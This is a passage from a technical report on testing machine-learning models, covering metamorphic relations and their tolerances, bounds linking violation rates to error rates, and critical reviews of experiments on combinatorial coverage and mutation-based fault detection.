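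A violation in that case means the model is unsuitable for foggy roads, and looking for a bug in the code would waste time. Tian and colleagues suggest adding the failing pictures to the training data and possibly changing the network's structure. The developers could also remove fog from the operational design domain. Chen and colleagues accordingly treat tests of relations from the specification as verification and tests of relations from user expectations as validation.

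User expectations can be wrong, however. Tian and colleagues also moved and rotated their pictures to imitate different camera positions. A road picture shifted sideways may resemble the view from a car closer to the kerb, which may well need a different steering angle. If the model's angle changes and violates the relation, the relation could be wrong rather than the model.

### Tolerances

A tester can require a classifier to return identical labels, but requiring identical steering angles would be too strict because several slightly different angles would all keep the car on the road. For example, a change of a tenth of a degree when fog is added is harmless. Tian and colleagues therefore allowed a squared deviation of up to λ times the model's mean squared error on the original images, where the tester chooses λ.

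Under this rule, a less accurate model gets a wider tolerance and could end up with fewer violations. If λ is 5, a model with a mean squared error of 4 square degrees may deviate by √20, or about 4.5 degrees, while a model with a mean squared error of 16 may deviate by √80, or about 8.9 degrees. A fixed limit in degrees would avoid this, but someone would have to justify the number, for instance from the width of the lane.

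In their directional tests, Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the sentiment score moved the wrong way by more than 0.1. Their invariance tests also have a threshold, though a less obvious one, because for two of the models they treated a text as neutral if its probability of being positive was between one third and two thirds. A shift from 0.66 to 0.67 therefore changes the label and breaks the relation, while a shift from 0.68 to 0.99 does not.

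Free text is harder to compare. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) used a semantic similarity measure to decide whether two answers agreed. In one task, the model had to state how two names in a text are related. For David Bowie and "Space Oddity", both "singer" and "author" are acceptable, but if the model gives one answer and then the other, the measure may count the difference as a violation. This problem did not arise in a task with only three permitted answers.

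Since widening the tolerance can only reduce the number of violations, a violation rate means little unless the report also gives the tolerance.

### Where relations come from

Testers have mostly invented metamorphic relations by thinking about the problem, and which ones they notice depends on how the problem is described. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the sine function. Its infinite series makes it easy to see that sin(−x) = −sin(x), because every term contains an odd power of x. The relation sin(π − x) = sin(x) is much harder to see from the series but is clear from a geometric definition. A pedestrian detector has neither kind of definition, so its testers rely on knowledge of roads, cameras and people.

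Ribeiro and colleagues gave testers a checklist in the form of a grid, which paired language abilities, such as handling negation or names, with types of test. In a user study, people with the tool wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. Some of the tests in the grid were ordinary labelled examples, so metamorphic relations account for only part of the improvement.

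Researchers have also tried to automate the generation of metamorphic relations. In *Metamorphic Relation Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found 75 papers on systematic methods published up to the end of 2023, 57 of them in the last five years of that period. The simplest method combines existing relations. For example, if brightening a picture should not change the steering angle and mirroring it should reverse the angle, then doing both should reverse the angle.

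METRIC, a method for finding metamorphic relations, has much in common with combinatorial testing. The tester compares two valid combinations of values at a time and decides whether their outputs have a definite relationship. For the detector, a tester comparing "day, clear, near" with "dusk, clear, near" might infer that a pedestrian visible in the first scene should also be detected in the second. A tester who has already listed factors for a covering array can therefore reuse that list to find relations.

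Other methods look for regularities in a program's own behaviour. One runs the program many times and searches for equations that fit the inputs and outputs. Li and colleagues warn that these equations may be invalid because the program may be faulty. The danger is greater with a learned model, where the correct behaviour is unknown. If a detector misses people in dark clothing, the search could produce a rule that darkening a person's coat should stop the detector from finding them, and the detector would pass a test based on that rule.

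A genetic search by Ayerdi and colleagues starts from runs already sorted into correct and incorrect, which reduces this danger but requires an oracle to sort them. Language models can also propose relations. Li and colleagues describe a study in which researchers asked GPT-3.5 for relations to test an automated parking module. The suggestions varied in quality, and people had to check which were valid. Newer models may well make better suggestions, but a plausible relation can still be false, as the example of the deleted C labels shows.

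### From violation rate to error rate

Hoang and colleagues' implication applies to a single pair, but testers usually report a violation rate over thousands of pairs. The bounds below extend the implication to rates and are original to this report.

Suppose that the changes preserve the correct label, so that each pair has one correct answer. Let e_s be the share of source outputs that are wrong, e_f the share of follow-up outputs that are wrong, and v the violation rate, which here is the share of pairs whose two outputs differ. Two different outputs cannot both be correct, so every violation contains at least one error. Therefore

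v ≤ e_s + e_f

Now consider a wrong follow-up output. Either the source output is wrong as well, or the source output is right and the two differ, which is a violation. This gives e_f ≤ e_s + v. The same argument with source and follow-up exchanged gives e_s ≤ e_f + v. Putting the three inequalities together,

|v − e_s| ≤ e_f ≤ e_s + v

If the model is wrong on 3% of the source pictures and violates the relation on 5% of the pairs, it is wrong on between 2% and 8% of the changed pictures. Both extremes are possible, as the following table shows for 1,000 pairs:

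| Source output | Follow-up output | Violation | Pairs, lowest e_f | Pairs, highest e_f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | no | 950 | 920 |
| right | wrong | yes | 20 | 50 |
| wrong | right | yes | 30 | 0 |
| wrong | wrong, same answer | no | 0 | 30 |
| wrong | wrong, different answer | yes | 0 | 0 |

Each column has 30 source errors and 50 violations. In the lowest case, the change corrects all 30 source errors and causes 20 new ones. In the highest case, the 30 errors persist and the change causes 50 more, for a total of 80. The highest case is probably closer to practice, since fog rarely helps a detector, but the two rates alone cannot confirm this.

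If all the source pictures are labelled and the change preserves the label, a tester doesn't need these bounds, because they can copy each label to the changed picture and count the errors directly. The bounds are useful when only a sample is labelled. For example, a company might pay for labels on 1,000 pictures, use them to estimate e_s, and run the relation on another 100,000 unlabelled pictures from the same source. The estimate of e_s then has sampling error, which carries over to both ends of the range.

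The two sets of pictures must come from the same mixture of conditions. An accuracy figure from the developer's test data cannot substitute for e_s if the source pictures come from a covering array that gives night and fog much more weight than that data does.

A similar bound holds for each pair of numerical outputs. If the model's steering angle for the original picture is within 2 degrees of the correct angle, and adding fog changes the model's angle by at most 3 degrees, then its angle in fog is within 5 degrees of the correct one, provided fog doesn't change the correct angle.

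### Without labels

Without labelled pictures, e_s is unknown and the only remaining constraint is v ≤ e_s + e_f. A violation rate of 5% then means that the two error rates average at least 2.5%. No violation rate, however small, gives an upper bound on that average.

More follow-ups can raise the lower bound on the number of wrong answers. Suppose a tester shows the detector ten versions of one picture at different brightness levels, all clear enough to see, and it reports a pedestrian in seven and nobody in three. At least three answers are wrong, but seven are wrong if the picture shows an empty road, so the tester can't assume the majority is right. Chen and colleagues similarly warn that a system choosing the output involved in the fewest violations can discard a correct answer and keep a wrong one.

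A classifier that labels every picture of a handwritten digit "3" shows why there is no upper bound. Brightening, rotating or blurring a picture never changes the label, so the classifier never violates an invariance and v is 0. But if the ten digits are equally common, it is wrong on 90% of the pictures. A small labelled sample would reveal this, because e_s would be about 90% and, with v at 0, the bounds would make e_f equal to e_s.

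Relations that specify how much the output should change don't always catch this kind of model either. A model that always outputs a steering angle of zero passes the fog test. It also passes the mirror test, since reversing the sign of zero leaves zero. Similarly, a sentiment model whose score never changes passes the directional tests on tweets because its score never becomes more positive.

To catch a model that ignores its input, a tester needs a change that alters the correct answer. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* pairs every harmless edit to a problem with one that changes the answer, such as reversing a comparison. According to the paper, harmless edits alone miss a model that disregards a changed condition and repeats a memorized result. With digits, the tester could replace a picture of a 4 with one of a 7, and the classifier that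 always answers "3" would fail every time.

Passing both kinds of test does not establish that a model is accurate. A classifier that recognizes every digit but reports the next one up, with 0 for 9, would be wrong on every picture. It would still satisfy every relation of both kinds, because its answer stays the same whenever the digit stays the same and changes whenever the digit changes.

A label rules this out because it specifies the answer. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) treats a labelled example as one more constraint, that this input has this label, and counts violations of all constraints in the same way. If labelled examples are the only constraints, the violation rate is the error rate. On this view, a metamorphic relation is a weaker constraint that a tester can apply to far more inputs because it takes little effort to apply.

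### When the change alters the correct answer

The bounds so far assume that every change preserves the correct label. Suppose instead that a share q of the changes alters it, for instance because the tester darkened a picture until the pedestrian was no longer visible. A violation can then occur when both outputs are correct. The opposite can happen as well, if the detector still reports a pedestrian whom nobody could see, which satisfies the relation although the answer is wrong. Both bounds loosen by q:

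|v − e_s| − q ≤ e_f ≤ e_s + v + q

With e_s at 3%, v at 5% and q at 1%, the error on the changed pictures is between 1% and 9%, instead of between 2% and 8%. Without labels, the two error rates must now add up to at least v − q, or 4%. If q is as large as v, every violation could be a false alarm, and the violation rate is no longer evidence that the model made any errors.

This can easily happen with an accurate model, because its violation rate is already low. The share of false alarms has varied widely between experiments, and people usually have to inspect a sample of the changed inputs to estimate q. Interpreting the violation rate therefore takes some human judgement, even when the metamorphic test uses no labels.

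## Experiments on whether coverage predicts model errors

Combinatorial coverage describes a data set, so it is evidence about a model only if gaps in the training data are associated with model errors. Several experiments have looked for this association. Laura Freeman, a statistician at Virginia Tech, co-authored all the main ones, so they do not independently confirm each other.

### Aircraft in satellite pictures

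*Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) proposed using coverage to compare two data sets. It illustrated the idea with transfer learning, in which developers take a model trained on one data set and use it on another. The example model decides whether a small satellite picture contains an aircraft. *ATTL*, by Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues, describes the experiment more fully. The data are 32,000 pictures of 20 by 20 pixels, a quarter of which show an aircraft. About two thirds of the pictures come from Southern California and the rest from Northern California.

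The pictures had almost no annotations apart from their location, so the researchers calculated twelve factors from the pixels: the mean and variance of red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. They divided each factor into three equal ranges and counted only the pairs that combine one range of a factor with one label, "plane" or "no plane", which gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs. The Southern pictures contain 60 of these pairs and the Northern pictures 67, although there are only half as many Northern pictures.

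Eight of the 67 Northern pairs are missing from the Southern set, so SDCC₂(North, South) is 8/67, or 0.12. Only one of the 60 Southern pairs is missing from the Northern set, which gives 0.02. If missing pairs cause errors, accuracy should drop more when a model trained in the south is tested in the north than in the reverse case, and it did. A neural network trained on Southern pictures was right on 98% of held-out Southern pictures but only 92.19% of Northern ones. Ahamed and colleagues report no drop in the opposite direction, though they give no accuracy figure.

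*Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020) lists the eight missing pairs, all of which involve aircraft in pictures that are dark or vary a lot in colour or brightness. A model trained without any dark pictures of aircraft would plausibly miss some aircraft in dark pictures.

But these gaps are too small to explain the drop. Fewer than 100 Northern pictures, less than 1% of the Northern set, contain a missing pair. Accuracy fell by almost six percentage points, or about 630 extra errors. Even if the model got every one of those pictures wrong, more than 500 of the extra errors would be on pictures whose pairs were all in the training data. The missing pairs look more like a result of some wider difference between the two regions. This is also only one comparison, and if SDCC were unrelated to accuracy, the result would still be in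 the predicted direction half the time.

Cody, Adams and colleagues also tried a rival measure, the statistical distance d between the two sets of pictures. It has a theoretical advantage, because learning theory supplies a bound of the form

error on new data ≤ error on old data + d + C

where C depends on such things as the complexity of the model. They offer no such bound for SDCC, and it would be hard to prove one, since two data sets can contain exactly the same pairs in completely different proportions.

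### Choosing pictures for retraining

If missing combinations cause errors, adding pictures that contain them should help. Ahamed and colleagues took every Northern picture that contained a missing combination, added these to the Southern training data, retrained the network and tested it on the remaining Northern pictures. For comparison, they repeated this with the same number of Northern pictures chosen at random. Each accuracy figure is the mean of three training runs:

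| Strength t | Combinations counted | Pictures added | Accuracy, chosen by coverage | Accuracy, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | with label | 150 | 94.22% | 94.12% |
| 3 | all | 240 | 95.14% | 94.41% |
| 4 | with label | 395 | 96.47% | 94.90% |
| 4 | all | 758 | 96.49% | 95.36% |
| 5 | with label | 879 | 97.08% | 96.15% |

With 150 pictures, the selection method made hardly any difference. With more, choosing by coverage did better than choosing at random every time, and 395 pictures chosen by coverage did slightly better than 879 random ones.

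However, the last two columns come from different test sets, as Ahamed and colleagues acknowledge. Moving the unfamiliar pictures into the training set removes them from the test set, which makes the test easier. Random selection leaves most of the unfamiliar pictures in the test set.

By a rough calculation, this could explain the whole difference in the last row even if both selections had produced equally good models. The model with random additions would have to be wrong on about 14% of the unfamiliar pictures, which is quite plausible for pictures that the researchers expected to be hard. In the row with 395 pictures, it would have to be wrong on about 47% of the unfamiliar pictures. That is less plausible, so coverage probably did help there, though by less than the difference in the table.

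Ahamed and colleagues recommended a cleaner experiment: testing one model on one test set and comparing its accuracy on pictures with and without missing combinations. Cody and colleagues ran this experiment in 2022 with handwritten digits.

### Rotated digits

Cody and colleagues trained a small network on 9,000 upright digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees, with 10,000 pictures for each angle. They added a fourth factor to the digit, loop and ink factors, using an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a picture into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. They reduced these numbers to two, which gave each picture a position on a square map, and divided the map into 25 cells. The fourth factor is the cell in which a picture falls.

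Four factors give each picture six pairs of values. A picture counts as covered if all six occur somewhere in the upright training data, and as uncovered if at least one doesn't. In the table, 0 stands for the upright digits and θ for the rotated ones:

| Angle θ | Accuracy | SDCC₂(0, θ) | SDCC₂(θ, 0) | Accuracy, covered | Accuracy, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | | |
| 15° | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
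| 30° | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 45° | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 60° | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 75° | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 90° | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Accuracy falls from 0.99 to 0.17 as SDCC₂(0, θ) rises from 0 to 0.28, and Cody and colleagues conclude that coverage correlates with error. But SDCC₂(0, θ) is the share of training pairs that are absent from the test pictures. Errors should come from pairs in the test pictures that the model never trained on, and SDCC₂(θ, 0) measures the share of those. It follows accuracy much less closely. It is 0.07 both at 15 degrees, where the model is almost always right, and at 75 degrees, where it is usually wrong. Across the six rotated sets, the correlation with accuracy is about −0.88 for SDCC₂(0, θ) and −0.44 for SDCC₂(θ, 0).

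The two columns together show that SDCC₂(0, θ) rises mostly because heavily rotated digits are less varied by this description, rather than because they contain new pairs. At 90 degrees, 72% of the upright pairs also occur in the rotated pictures, and these shared pairs make up 91% of all the rotated pairs. The rotated pictures therefore contain only about 79% (0.72/0.91) as many different pairs as the upright ones. One possible reason is that the autoencoder, which learned only from upright digits, encodes sideways ones in a smaller part of its latent space. Whatever the reason, any quantity that increases steadily as a digit turns, including the angle itself, would correlate with accuracy in this table.

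The last two columns are better evidence because they compare pictures at the same angle. As the theory predicts, the model does worse on uncovered pictures at every angle. At 45 degrees, it gets 49% of covered pictures right but only 18% of uncovered ones.

Most of the errors still fall on covered pictures. At 45 degrees, 8,317 pictures are covered and 1,683 are not, so the accuracy figures imply about 4,200 errors on covered pictures and 1,400 on uncovered ones. Removing every uncovered picture would raise accuracy only from 0.44 to 0.49, compared with the same model's 0.99 on upright digits. At 30 degrees, more than nine in ten errors are on covered pictures.

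The digit factor creates a further problem because the digit is the correct answer. Suppose a rotated 7 lands in a cell of the map that contained only 1s and 4s during training. The picture counts as uncovered because the training data lacks the pair of "7" and that cell. But this is nearly the same as observing that the picture doesn't look like a 7, so a classifier will tend to get it wrong. A tester also needs the label to work out whether the picture is covered. The correlation vanished without the autoencoder factor, but Cody and colleagues do not report what happens without the digit factor.

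One variation by Cody and colleagues suggests that the label matters. They relaxed the definition so that a picture counted as uncovered if its cell of the map contained any uncovered picture. This makes much less use of each picture's own label, and most of the gap disappeared. At 45 degrees the accuracies were 0.55 and 0.39, and at 75 and 90 degrees the uncovered pictures were slightly easier than the covered ones. Cody and colleagues take this as a sign that combinations carry information that single factors lack. That may be true, but these combinations include the label, which is what the model has to predict.

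### Training on the gaps

Cody and colleagues also tested whether coverage can guide the choice of training data. They compared a network trained on 9,000 digits at 15 degrees with one trained on 12,000 digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees, using 30,000 new test pictures at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The second network's training data left 232 of the test pictures uncovered, compared with 1,337 for the first. The second network classified about 85% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 73% for the first.

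This is weak evidence for coverage, since the second network had a third more training data and had already trained at one of the three test angles. The study describes only 10,000 pictures per angle, so the 30-degree test probably included some of the training pictures. SDCC was nearly the same for the two training sets, at 0.078 and 0.070. A clear difference appeared only when the researchers counted uncovered pictures instead of missing pairs, which fits the complaint that presence or absence is too crude a measure for learned models.

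Cody and colleagues also fine-tuned the network trained on upright digits, training it further on digits rotated by 60, 75 and 90 degrees. Using only uncovered pictures did not improve accuracy, and mixing 50 or 100 of them into a random sample was worse than using the random sample alone. Only the relaxed definition helped, because it led them to sample from unfamiliar regions of the map instead of picking the strangest individual pictures.

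They suggest that uncovered pictures are edge cases, and that a model learns little about ordinary rotated digits from edge cases alone. Adding such pictures did raise accuracy in the aircraft study, but there Ahamed and colleagues added a few hundred of them to more than 20,000 ordinary pictures, most of which the model could already classify. For digits rotated 60 degrees or more, the network was wrong on most pictures of every kind and needed ordinary examples first.

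### Coverage inside the network

The digit study was also a reply to critics. In *DeepCT* (2019), Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues applied combinatorial coverage to the network itself. They treated the neurons in a layer as factors and ranges of their activation as values, and measured coverage as the share of combinations of these values that a test set produces. This extends neuron coverage as pairwise testing extends single-factor testing.

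Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, made two objections to such measures, which Cody and colleagues quote. The first is that natural inputs produce only a tiny minority of the possible combinations, while most of the rest belong to adversarial inputs, which somebody has altered to cause errors. A tester who tries to raise coverage would then mostly collect artificial pictures that no camera would take. The second is that, when they tested networks on natural inputs, a test set's coverage of the network was a poor guide to how many errors it revealed.

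Cody and colleagues accept that the first objection may hold for *DeepCT*, but argue that it does not apply to SDCC, which compares two sets of natural data and never refers to all possible combinations. This is a fair defence of SDCC, but it does not answer the objection to *DeepCT*.

Their answer to the second objection is much weaker. They hold that the table of rotated digits "clearly falsif[ies]" the experiments of Li, Ma and colleagues, and that input coverage is a valid test of the claim because it amounts to coverage of the network's input layer. But the input layer of a digit network receives 784 pixel values. The digit study instead used four other factors, with the stated aim of avoiding meaningless interactions between pixels. One of the four is the label, which the network never receives, and another comes from a different network.

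The correlation also runs in the wrong direction for a testing criterion, which is useful if test sets with higher coverage reveal more errors. In the digit table, the test sets with the most errors contain the fewest of the training pairs. The result therefore doesn't contradict Li, Ma and colleagues. They could be right about neuron coverage while Cody and colleagues are right that the composition of the data matters. Later findings on neuron coverage are more in line with the critics. Pavlitskaya and colleagues, for example, got no benefit from it when choosing images for retraining.

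### Six other data sets

Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, moved from images to six public tabular data sets about wine, rice, yeast, cars, breast cancer and a balance scale. They cite earlier work that found that the usefulness of coverage depends heavily on the data set, and they hoped to reduce this dependence with metric learning. Metric learning transforms the features so that items of the same class lie closer together and those of different classes further apart.

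They trained three kinds of simple classifier on 80% of each data set, tested them on the other 20%, and divided the test items into those classified correctly and those classified incorrectly. For each group, they calculated the share of training combinations missing from it. They took a wider gap between the two shares to mean that coverage predicted errors better. In each of 18 comparisons (six data sets, each at t = 2, 3 and 4), they compared the best of three metric-learning methods with the original features. Metric learning widened the gap in ten comparisons, made no significant difference in five, and narrowed it in three, all on the rice data.

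That count may overstate metric learning's advantage, because taking the best of three methods each time gives it three chances to win. The researchers also learned the transformations from all the data, including the labels of the test items, which nobody has when a model is in use.

A more basic problem with the gap is that the two groups differ in size. A test set for the wine data holds about 36 wines, and a decision tree classifies about 31 correctly and 5 incorrectly. Thirteen features form 78 pairs, so 5 wines contain at most 390 different value pairs, while 31 wines can contain several times as many. As a group, the misclassified wines will therefore lack more of the value pairs in the training data, even if the errors are completely random.

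Two of Cody and Freeman's results are what one would expect from this effect. The gap was close to zero only for a decision tree on the yeast data, where accuracy was 48% and the two groups were therefore almost equal in size. The gap also tended to grow with accuracy, and higher accuracy makes the wrongly classified group smaller. Cody and Freeman interpret the second result as a sign that coverage predicts errors better for more accurate classifiers. The difference in group size would be a simpler explanation, and comparing the errors with random groups of the same size would help settle which explanation is right.

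### Removing a combination on purpose

All of these studies compare data sets that differ in many ways at once. Systematic inclusion and exclusion, a method described by Lanus and Freeman, is closer to a controlled experiment because the researchers decide which combination is missing. They first build a test set that contains every combination. Then, for each combination, they train a model from scratch on a training set that lacks it and compare the model's results on test images with and without that combination. The size of the training set, the type of model and the training settings stay the same.

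Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in slides that share the title of the digit study, give results for RarePlanes, a set of satellite pictures with labelled aircraft. They measured precision, the share of reported aircraft that are real, and recall, the share of real aircraft that the model finds. The table shows p-values, where a small value means that a difference as large as the observed one would be unlikely if leaving out the factor's combinations had no effect:

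| Factor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Biome (type of landscape) | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 |
| Picture resolution | 0.0296 | 0.0237 |
| Season | 0.1493 | 0.0383 |
| Largest camera angle | 0.6406 | 0.2393 |

By the usual threshold of 0.05, landscape, hour and resolution affect both measures, season affects only recall, and camera angle affects neither. Running ten tests raises the chance of a false positive, and dividing the threshold by ten, a common and rather strict correction, leaves only landscape and hour of day significant. The p-values don't measure the size of the effects, so a statistically significant factor could lower performance by only a fraction of a percentage point.

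This experiment is probably the best evidence that missing combinations can do harm, because the researchers created the gap themselves. It also shows why a single coverage percentage can mislead. Missing combinations of camera angle lower the percentage as much as missing combinations of landscape, but only the landscape gap made a detectable difference in this experiment. A tester could use the method to remove unimportant factors before measuring coverage, but it cannot find important factors that nobody recorded. It also requires many models, because ten factors with four values each have 720 pairs of values, and each pair needs its own model.

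### How often a combination appears

Comparing models trained with and without a combination of feature values does not show how the combination's frequency affects performance. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined this in a pilot study with several classical machine-learning algorithms on one public data set. They varied how unevenly combinations appeared in the training data and found that greater imbalance could worsen or improve performance. Adding more data did not always remove the effect. Standard methods for ranking feature importance also failed to predict which imbalances would affect performance.

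This makes frequency harder to use, because setting a minimum number of examples for each combination would be enough only if gaps always did harm and surpluses never did. Training data that contain every combination equally often may suit a model less well than uneven data, for example if the unevenness matches real use. One pilot study cannot establish when this happens, but it is a reason not to treat balance as a goal in itself.

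### Deciding which data to label

Coverage might also save money on labels. In active learning, a program chooses which unlabelled items a person should label next, usually those the current model is least certain about. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* tested coverage as a basis for this choice on six public data sets. It scored each unlabelled item by the combinations it contained that were missing from the labelled data, counting combinations of up to six factors and giving less weight to larger ones. The limit of six comes from records of failures in ordinary software.

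Choosing items by this score alone did not work very well. With the original model, it was worse than choosing at random on four of the six data sets, though never by more than about 2%. The measure was the area under a curve of performance against the number of items labelled, so methods that learn quickly score higher.

Multiplying the coverage score by the model's uncertainty worked better. The combined method beat random choice on five of the six data sets, by 0.2% to 6.5%, and also beat uncertainty alone on five. Its main advantage appeared when the researchers used the labelled data to train a different kind of model. In the eight cases where the new model was at least 5% better than the original, only the combined method never did worse than random choice. Some of these gains were tiny (the smallest was 0.09%), and the averages come from only three runs on the same split of the data.

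The fine-tuning experiment on digits gave a similar result. Items with missing combinations were not especially useful for training on their own, but coverage helped when combined with either the model's uncertainty or a broader sample from unfamiliar regions.

### Larger models and newer work

Most of these experiments used small models. The digit classifier has two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, and the active-learning experiments used no neural networks. Results on 20-by-20-pixel images may not carry over to a model trained on billions of varied images or documents, because nobody has a complete list of the factors in such training data.

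Recent papers deal with related questions instead of repeating the experiments at a larger scale. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) studies an extreme case of missing pairs, in which each training example has only one active factor but test examples have several. Standard methods, including conventionally trained neural networks, predict the combined effect poorly. This gives some theoretical support to the idea behind pairwise coverage, because the training data cover every factor separately but lack the information the model needs to predict their combined effect. However, the paper studies regression, and a classifier can sometimes choose the right label even when it gets the interaction wrong.

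*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) derives how much randomly drawn training data is enough for k-coverage, a different measure, to include every input of the intended kind with high probability. The result concerns tasks with a known structure, which street photographs lack.

*TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, objects that existing combinatorial methods for such systems aim for diverse tests and coverage but don't predict how interactions affect a model's behaviour. This describes test generation and *DeepCT* reasonably well. It is less fair to inclusion and exclusion, which directly measures the effect of a missing interaction, but only after someone has trained a model without it.

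### Which claims these results support

The second of the five claims a tester might want to make is that the tests exercised certain conditions. Coverage establishes this by counting, so that claim needs no experiment. The experiments bear mainly on the first and fourth claims.

Missing combinations seem to be a good place to look for evidence of the first claim, that a defect exists. At 15 degrees, the digit network was wrong on 19% of uncovered pictures and 4% of covered ones, so a tester who could identify the uncovered pictures would find almost five times as many errors per picture by examining them instead of covered ones. The advantage is limited because only 161 of the 10,000 pictures were uncovered, and they accounted for about 7% of the errors. It would also be smaller if the tester had to identify the uncovered pictures without using their labels.

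The experiments do not support the fourth claim, that accuracy in given conditions is at least x. Accuracy on covered digits, those whose every pair of values had appeared in training, ranged from 96% down to 21% depending on the angle, which was not one of the listed factors. A developer can reasonably respond to a missing combination of landscape and hour of day by collecting more pictures, or by not using the model in those conditions until someone has tested it there. Even when no combination is missing, the model's accuracy in given conditions still has to be tested.

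## Experiments on metamorphic testing: faults found and false alarms

Unlike coverage, metamorphic testing checks a model's outputs, but it can miss a fault or report a violation when the model made no error. Researchers have mostly measured these two problems in separate experiments. They estimate the detection rate by planting known faults in machine-learning code and counting how many the metamorphic relations detect. They estimate the false-alarm rate by asking people whether the changed inputs still make sense.

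### Planting faults

Testers can't work out what share of a program's faults they have found, because nobody knows how many there are. Mutation analysis avoids this by adding faults on purpose. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus sign. The tester runs the same tests on every mutant, and the detection rate is the share of mutants that fail at least one test.

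Some planted changes have no effect on the program's behaviour, so no test could expose them, and testers try not to count them. Planted faults also tend to be small slips, whereas a programmer may misunderstand an entire formula. Xie and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which mutants (program versions with planted faults) were a good substitute for real faults when comparing testing methods. A detection rate is therefore more useful for ranking methods than for predicting how many real faults a method will catch.

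### Nearest neighbours and naive Bayes

Xie and colleagues planted faults in the two Weka classifiers whose original code they had already tested. After discarding versions that crashed or would not compile, they had 24 faulty versions of the nearest-neighbour classifier and 26 of naive Bayes. They used 300 random inputs, each consisting of a small training set and one case to classify, to check 11 relations for nearest neighbour and nine for naive Bayes.

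The experiments used only relations that correct code must satisfy. For some of the nearest-neighbour relations, this meant setting k to 1. When k is 1, deleting the training examples of a losing label cannot change the prediction, because the single nearest neighbour has the winning label and stays in the data.

The relations caught 19 of the 24 nearest-neighbour faults and 20 of the 26 naive Bayes faults. Two relations, renaming the labels and deleting a losing label, together caught all the 19 detected nearest-neighbour faults. Rescaling the data caught no nearest-neighbour faults but 18 of the naive Bayes faults, so a tester has to consider the program when ranking relations.

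Xie and colleagues treat three of the five missed nearest-neighbour faults as equivalent to correct code because the tests never ran the changed lines. Excluding these raises the detection rate from 79% to 90.5%, and a similar adjustment for naive Bayes raises it from 77% to 90.9%. However, the tests would also miss real faults on lines they never run, so the lower figures are a better estimate of how many faults they detect.

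Most of the faults caused violations only occasionally. On average, 3.65% of nearest-neighbour pairs and 11.19% of naive Bayes pairs violated their relation. One nearest-neighbour fault violated only two relations, in 4.67% and 3% of pairs. Testing the relation it violated more often with ten random inputs instead of 300 would miss the fault 62% of the time (0.9533¹⁰).

Saha and Kanewala (2019), in *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers*, tried the same 11 relations on 709 faults in the same nearest-neighbour program. The relations caught only 105 of them (14.8%), even though the tests ran every changed line. Saha and Kanewala think the original 24 faults did not represent the range of possible faults well, because those faults came from a selected set of code changes. The number of inputs may also matter, since several of their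 comparisons used only ten source tests per relation.

The paper's figures are hard to reconcile, though. The relations caught 105 of the 709 faults overall, or 14.8%, but they caught 43.6% of a random sample of 100 faults made by one of the two mutation tools. That tool made 609 of the 709 faults. Even if it had made all 105 of the faults caught, the relations would have caught only 17% of its faults, and a random sample of 100 would almost never show 44%. The 14.8% may therefore be too low, but the paper's higher figures, 35% and 44%, are still well below 79%.

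### Image classifiers

Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, planted faults in two image programs. The first recognizes handwritten digits with a support vector machine, a method that learns boundaries between classes. In its simplest form, the method compares two pictures a and b by multiplying matching pixels and adding the results:

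a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …

Because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, each test picture must keep the same label and score if the tester rearranges the pixels in the same way in every training and test picture and retrains the classifier. Dwarakanath and colleagues proved this and similar relations from the formulas, so a violation can only come from the code or from rounding.

The relations caught all six faults planted in this program, but all six were versions of one mistake, reading the digit's label from the wrong column of the data file. Rearranging the columns easily exposes that mistake because the program then reads different numbers as the labels.

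The second program trains ResNet-32, a deep neural network, to sort colour photographs into ten classes. Dwarakanath and colleagues swapped the colour channels, or rotated and flipped all the pictures, in both the training and the test data. They did not rearrange pixels arbitrarily because that would destroy the local patterns the network uses. After retraining, the network should have about the same test loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the correct labels.

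The loss will not be exactly the same across the changed versions because training may arrive at different weights, so the relation needs a tolerance. In trials with fault-free code, the standard deviation of the loss across these versions never exceeded 4.8. The researchers reported a fault if it exceeded 9. Any threshold from 5 to 9 would have caught the same number of faults, but a threshold of 10 would have missed two more.

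Two other relations needed no retraining. The program standardizes every picture by subtracting the mean pixel value μ and dividing by the standard deviation σ. Multiplying all the pixels by a positive constant k should therefore make no difference:

(kx − kμ) / (kσ) = (x − μ) / σ

These two relations caught two faults, one of which the retraining relations had missed. Together, the four relations caught 8 of the 16 faults in the ResNet program.

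Four of the eight undetected faults changed the network's architecture, for example by giving it more adjustable parameters than the programmer intended. A network with the wrong architecture can still learn equally well from the original and colour-swapped pictures, so the relation reveals no inconsistency.

The paper reports that the relations caught 20 of 28 faults (71%). That total counts the six faults in the digit program twice, once for each of two forms of the support vector machine. Counting each fault once gives 14 of 22 (64%).

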